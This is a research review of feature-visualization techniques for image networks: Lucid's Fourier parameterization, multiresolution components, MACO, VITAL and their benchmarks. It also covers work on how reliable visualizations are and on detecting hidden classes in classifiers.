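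This is evidence that missing information was not the main obstacle for that network, since new coordinates cannot restore what the network has discarded. It does not show that checkerboards were the cause, because better coordinates could help with any badly balanced gradient. The implementation also uses random transformations, which some earlier implementations lacked.

### Low-resolution tensors and later software

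Lucid also has a function derived more directly from the pyramid, lowres_tensor, which stores a small grid of numbers and smoothly enlarges it to full size. The documentation for Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, compares this to a Laplacian pyramid but calls it "a bit more general".

The Lucid notebook on blending neurons uses these grids to keep eyes and other landmarks in the same place across six pictures. Each picture has its own Fourier coefficients, and the program adds shared grids at a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of full size. An 8 by 8 grid used alone for a 128-pixel picture scores only 363, compared with 6,464 for a full-size grid. A small grid can't represent most images by itself, but adding it to a full-size parameterization removes that limit.

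Adding the grids also favors coarse structure. Each number in an 8 by 8 grid controls a block of roughly 16 by 16 pixels, so its gradient is approximately the sum of 256 pixel gradients. The sum is 256 times as large as one pixel gradient if they all agree, but only about 16 times as large if they are independent noise.

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) built images entirely from such components, ranging from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels. They optimized the images to match text descriptions according to CLIP, a network that compares images with text. Optimizing pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding random shifts and noise and using several CLIP models at once gave some structure, but coherent pictures appeared only with the multiresolution components.

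The power of the finished images fell with spatial frequency f as about 1/f². Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why the method works, but a rough calculation explains the slope. They used plain gradient steps, so every component large enough to contain a given wave contributes to its growth, and the smaller of these contribute more. If the image includes every size in the range, the contributions add up to a multiplier of about 1/f at low frequencies. A gradient of equal strength at all frequencies would then produce power falling as 1/f².

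Lucid is no longer under development. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, lists its repository as archived and last changed in February 2023. Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2, according to its readme. Lucent, whose developers are not affiliated with Lucid's, keeps the Fourier transform and decorrelated colors on by default. Researchers also use the method outside these libraries. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) combines Fourier coefficients, Adam and color decorrelation to make images that maximize a model's prediction of activity in parts of the human brain.

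In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the multiresolution version to Gemma 3, a Google language model that accepts images. They took the model's internal representation of a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer and optimized an image to produce a similar representation there. The image was a sum of components at sizes from 448 pixels down to 8. GPT-5 recognized about half of the animal images optimized at the first layer when told that the subject was an animal. Earlier studies had found that models like Gemma align images with text only in their middle and late layers.

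## How the Fourier parameterization performs on newer networks

Unlike GoogLeNet, many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and let each patch exchange information with all the others. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that Lucid's Fourier parameterization controls high frequencies poorly on such a network. They made ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared the average spectrum of these images with that of ImageNet's training photographs. The visualizations had much more energy at high frequencies. The researchers did not see this excess on older networks such as VGG.

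Fel and colleagues suggest that Lucid's boost to the low frequencies stops working in very deep networks. They did not test depth separately, and a transformer differs from VGG in many other ways. The Fourier coordinates allow the problem because they slow the growth of fine detail without limiting it. Fine detail can therefore catch up if a network's gradient is steadier for fine patterns than for broad shapes.

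The pictures in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* suggest a milder decline. Its Fourier images for the ladybug class show red and black spots for a vision transformer, as they do for three convolutional networks, but the transformer's images are more diffuse and lack clear boundaries. This comparison is visual and not based on scores.

### Fixing the strength of every frequency

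Fel and colleagues' method, magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), adjusts only the phases φ of the Fourier coefficients, which set the positions of the waves:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

The magnitudes r, which set the waves' strengths, stay fixed at their averages over ImageNet photographs, so the picture has a natural spectrum at every step. The idea comes from experiments showing that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

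Pyramid normalization sets the strength of each frequency band in an update, whereas MACO sets the strength of each frequency in the finished image. MACO can therefore produce only images with the average spectrum, a limit that preconditioning doesn't impose. Even for a channel that responds only to fine texture, MACO produces an image with the usual amount of broad shading.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 500 class visualizations from two vision transformers and a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. They ran the images through six other classifiers and measured how often each one predicted the intended class. For the ResNet, the rates were 82 to 97 percent with MACO and 20 to 64 percent with the Fourier parameterization. For the standard vision transformer, they were 48 to 84 percent with MACO and 25 to 62 percent with the Fourier parameterization.

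Another score used a network's internal features to measure the distance between a visualization and photographs of its class. On newer networks, MACO's distances were 19 to 40 percent lower than those of the Fourier images. The Fourier images' distances were only 3 to 5 percent lower than those of images made by optimizing pixels with the same random transformations.

Most of MACO's advantage appeared only when its fixed magnitudes were combined with random crops and noise. Fel and colleagues used ten of Lucid's transformations for the Fourier images, but for MACO they added random noise and showed the network random crops, each covering about a quarter of the picture on average. On FlexiViT, one of the two transformers, they also removed these additions step by step. With none left, MACO's distance was 707, compared with 736 for Fourier images without transformations. MACO was slightly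 worse on FID, a standard measure of how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, at 325 against 313.

They also ran a study with 174 people. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose which copy they thought would activate an output unit more. Some participants saw MACO pictures of the unit, some saw Fourier pictures, and some saw none. The odds of a correct answer were almost twice as high with plain MACO pictures as with Fourier ones. The estimated odds were about 30 percent higher with Fourier pictures than with no pictures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

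That result pools VGG16, a ResNet and a vision transformer. Participants found the transformer hardest to predict overall. But a statistical model that let each method's effect vary by network fit no better than a simpler one, so the study gives no clear evidence that Fourier pictures help less on the transformer than on the other two networks.

### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches an image's activations to those of real photographs instead of maximizing them. To picture a class, the method records the activations of 50 training photographs of that class in several layers. For each channel, it sorts the values from each photograph, averages the sorted lists, and changes the generated image until its sorted values match the average. This discourages repetition, because a picture full of repeated dog faces would produce too many high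 values. However, sorting discards positions, and some of the pictures, such as one of a Persian cat, have unrealistic local structure. To picture a unit inside the network, the method uses the photograph patches that activate the unit most as references, and weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit.

Görgün and colleagues made three pictures of each ImageNet class with each method and counted how often the target network itself named the right class:

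| Target network | Type | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet121 | Convolutional | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | Transformer | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | Transformer | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% |

The Fourier and MACO versions used the same crops and noise here, so this comparison is a better test of MACO's fixed magnitudes. Fixing the magnitudes helped on four networks and hurt on DenseNet121. The Fourier version also had its lowest rate on DenseNet121, a convolutional network, so its difficulties are not specific to transformers.

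Görgün and colleagues measured far lower rates for MACO than Fel and colleagues did in their benchmark, where other classifiers recognized most of MACO's ResNet pictures. The two teams used different software, ResNet versions and picture sizes. Size alone can greatly change the rate. When Görgün and colleagues rendered MACO's ResNet50 pictures at 1,024 pixels instead of 224, it fell from 29.4 to 2.1 percent. The percentages therefore reflect the implementation as much as the method.

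The comparison with VITAL is uneven because VITAL steers each picture toward photographs of the right class, while the Fourier version does not optimize toward any photographs and MACO uses one average spectrum for all classes. CLIP, which had no part in making the pictures, recognized 56 to 68 percent of VITAL's pictures and 2 to 10 percent of the Fourier version's. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other classes to the references for ResNet50, the share of VITAL's pictures that CLIP recognized fell from 67 to 47 percent, a drop that came entirely from the photographs because the network was the same.

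The target network still classified 99.9 percent of the images correctly in that test, which suggests that its accuracy is a poor measure of how clear the images are. With DeepInversion, an earlier method that directly raises the class score, ResNet50 classified 100 percent of the images correctly, but CLIP recognized only 30 percent.

Görgün and colleagues also ran a three-part study with 58 people. Participants rated class pictures against the class name, rated pictures of inner units against the patches that activate those units most, and described class pictures in their own words. VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings as the other methods in the first two parts. The second part favored VITAL because it builds its pictures from the same kind of patches. In the third part, where participants had no such clue, the typical description of a VITAL picture was clearly closer to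 the class name, as measured by a text model, than descriptions of DeepInversion or MACO pictures. This part did not include Fourier images.

In a smaller study, 42 people did the covered-photograph task for four ResNet50 classes. They answered correctly 90.5 percent of the time with Fourier pictures, 92.9 percent with MACO and 100 percent with VITAL. Görgün and colleagues do not report results for a group that saw no pictures, which makes the high scores hard to interpret. In a pilot for Fel and colleagues' study, people who saw no pictures were right 83 percent of the time, and the team then made the task harder.

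### Splitting the image instead of the gradient

Direct Ascent Synthesis, in which Fort and Whitaker build an image from components between 1 by 1 and 224 by 224 pixels, is closer to Mordvintsev's pyramid. But the pyramid splits the gradient, while Direct Ascent Synthesis splits the image's parameters. Let Uᵣ be the operation that enlarges component r to full size, and g the gradient for the full-size sum. A plain gradient step on all the components changes that sum by

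η · Σ UᵣUᵣᵀg

The multiplier in front of g is fixed, so if the fine detail in the gradient becomes ten times stronger, it also becomes ten times stronger in the update. The pyramid would cancel that change because it divides each band by its current strength. Direct Ascent Synthesis discourages noise but doesn't rule it out, because its largest component can hold any image, including pure noise.

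Fort and Whitaker's images had a 1/f² spectrum, whereas Fel and colleagues found an excess of high frequencies, even though the CLIP models were vision transformers too. But the two experiments had different objectives, and Fort and Whitaker did not try Fourier coefficients. They judged their ablation by eye, from three pictures. They say that neither the multiresolution components nor the random shifts and noise are enough alone, but the ablation does not include the multiresolution components without the shifts and noise. They also found that some CLIP models gave especially poor images for no obvious reason.

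Wybitul and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 in January 2026, and the results again depended heavily on the network. GPT-5 recognized almost none of the images made from Gemma 3's layers 15 and 20, but its recognition rate showed no such drop for the middle layers of InternVL 3, another model that accepts pictures. Without a hint about the category, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals, and people would struggle to recognize many of the images. Some images contained written words for the concept instead of a picture of it. Wybitul and colleagues treat their recognition rates as a lower bound because a bad image may only mean that the optimization failed.

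### The Lucid recipe in 2026

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied the Fourier method to Meta's TRIBE v2, a model that predicts activity across the cortex using features from a 40-layer video transformer. Bladon and Bent made images that maximize the predicted response in seven visual areas. Images for the earliest area had small oriented edges, and those for an area that responds to faces had eyes, noses and mouths. Images for an area that responds to scenes had straight lines but no recognizable scene.

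Keeping noise down required further restrictions. The coefficient grid was 64 by 64 for a 256-pixel image, which leaves out waves shorter than about 8 pixels, and the main images were gray. Distracting fine texture returned in a color version. The image with the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response. In the face area, the color version's predicted response was 0.343, almost the same as the gray version's 0.339, and both were about four times the response to a photograph of a face, 0.080.

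Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, use Fourier coefficients to inspect a classifier for a hidden class. A hidden class arises when training images of something outside the official categories are labeled as a known class. The detector searches for an input that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class, but whose internal features resemble those of none of the known classes. Detection scored 0.89 out of 1 for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 0.77 for those trained on a subset of TinyImageNet.

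After detection, the suspected class is drawn by optimizing Fourier coefficients, because optimizing pixels produced high-frequency artifacts. The formula is Lucid's, with the scaling s(f) raised to an adjustable power. The drawings include cross shapes for airplanes and triangular sails for ships. These classifiers are fairly small convolutional networks, so the results do not conflict with the problems seen with transformers.

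### Clean pictures and what a unit does

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that even a clear visualization can mislead people about how a unit responds to photographs. At each layer of GoogLeNet, they compared the activations produced by standard Fourier visualizations of a class with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0. In many of these layers, the activations for crocodile photographs were no more similar to those for crocodile visualizations than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza.

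Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels in ResNet-50 that do not activate for any ImageNet training image. Their visualizations looked like those of ordinary channels, so a normal-looking visualization does not prove that the network uses the pattern on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues could also alter a network so that its visualizations showed something unrelated to its normal behavior.

Geirhos and colleagues then proved a general limit on feature visualization. At best, visualization finds the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activation, but many functions share those two points and differ everywhere else. Without strong assumptions about the unit, nobody can guarantee a better prediction of its activation on a new image than the midpoint of those two values. This is a worst-case result, so visualizations could still be informative about most units in practice, and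 they say the method is not a "dead end".

Fel and colleagues cite this work and accept that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network. Their human study partly addresses the problem, because people who saw MACO pictures predicted a unit's responses better than people who saw none. But the study covered 19 output classes and no inner channels, whose meaning is much harder to guess. VITAL addresses the difference in processing more directly by matching activations in several layers, though it would have little to match for a channel that no photograph activates.

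A clean picture is weak evidence that a method explains a unit well, because reference photographs or a fixed natural spectrum can make a picture cleaner without making it more accurate. A better test is whether people who see the picture predict the unit's response to new photographs more accurately than people who do not. Cleaning can also hide a spurious feature that the network relies on. Fel and colleagues note that a picture may need an unnatural spectrum to reveal such a feature, and that picture could score worse on their own benchmark.
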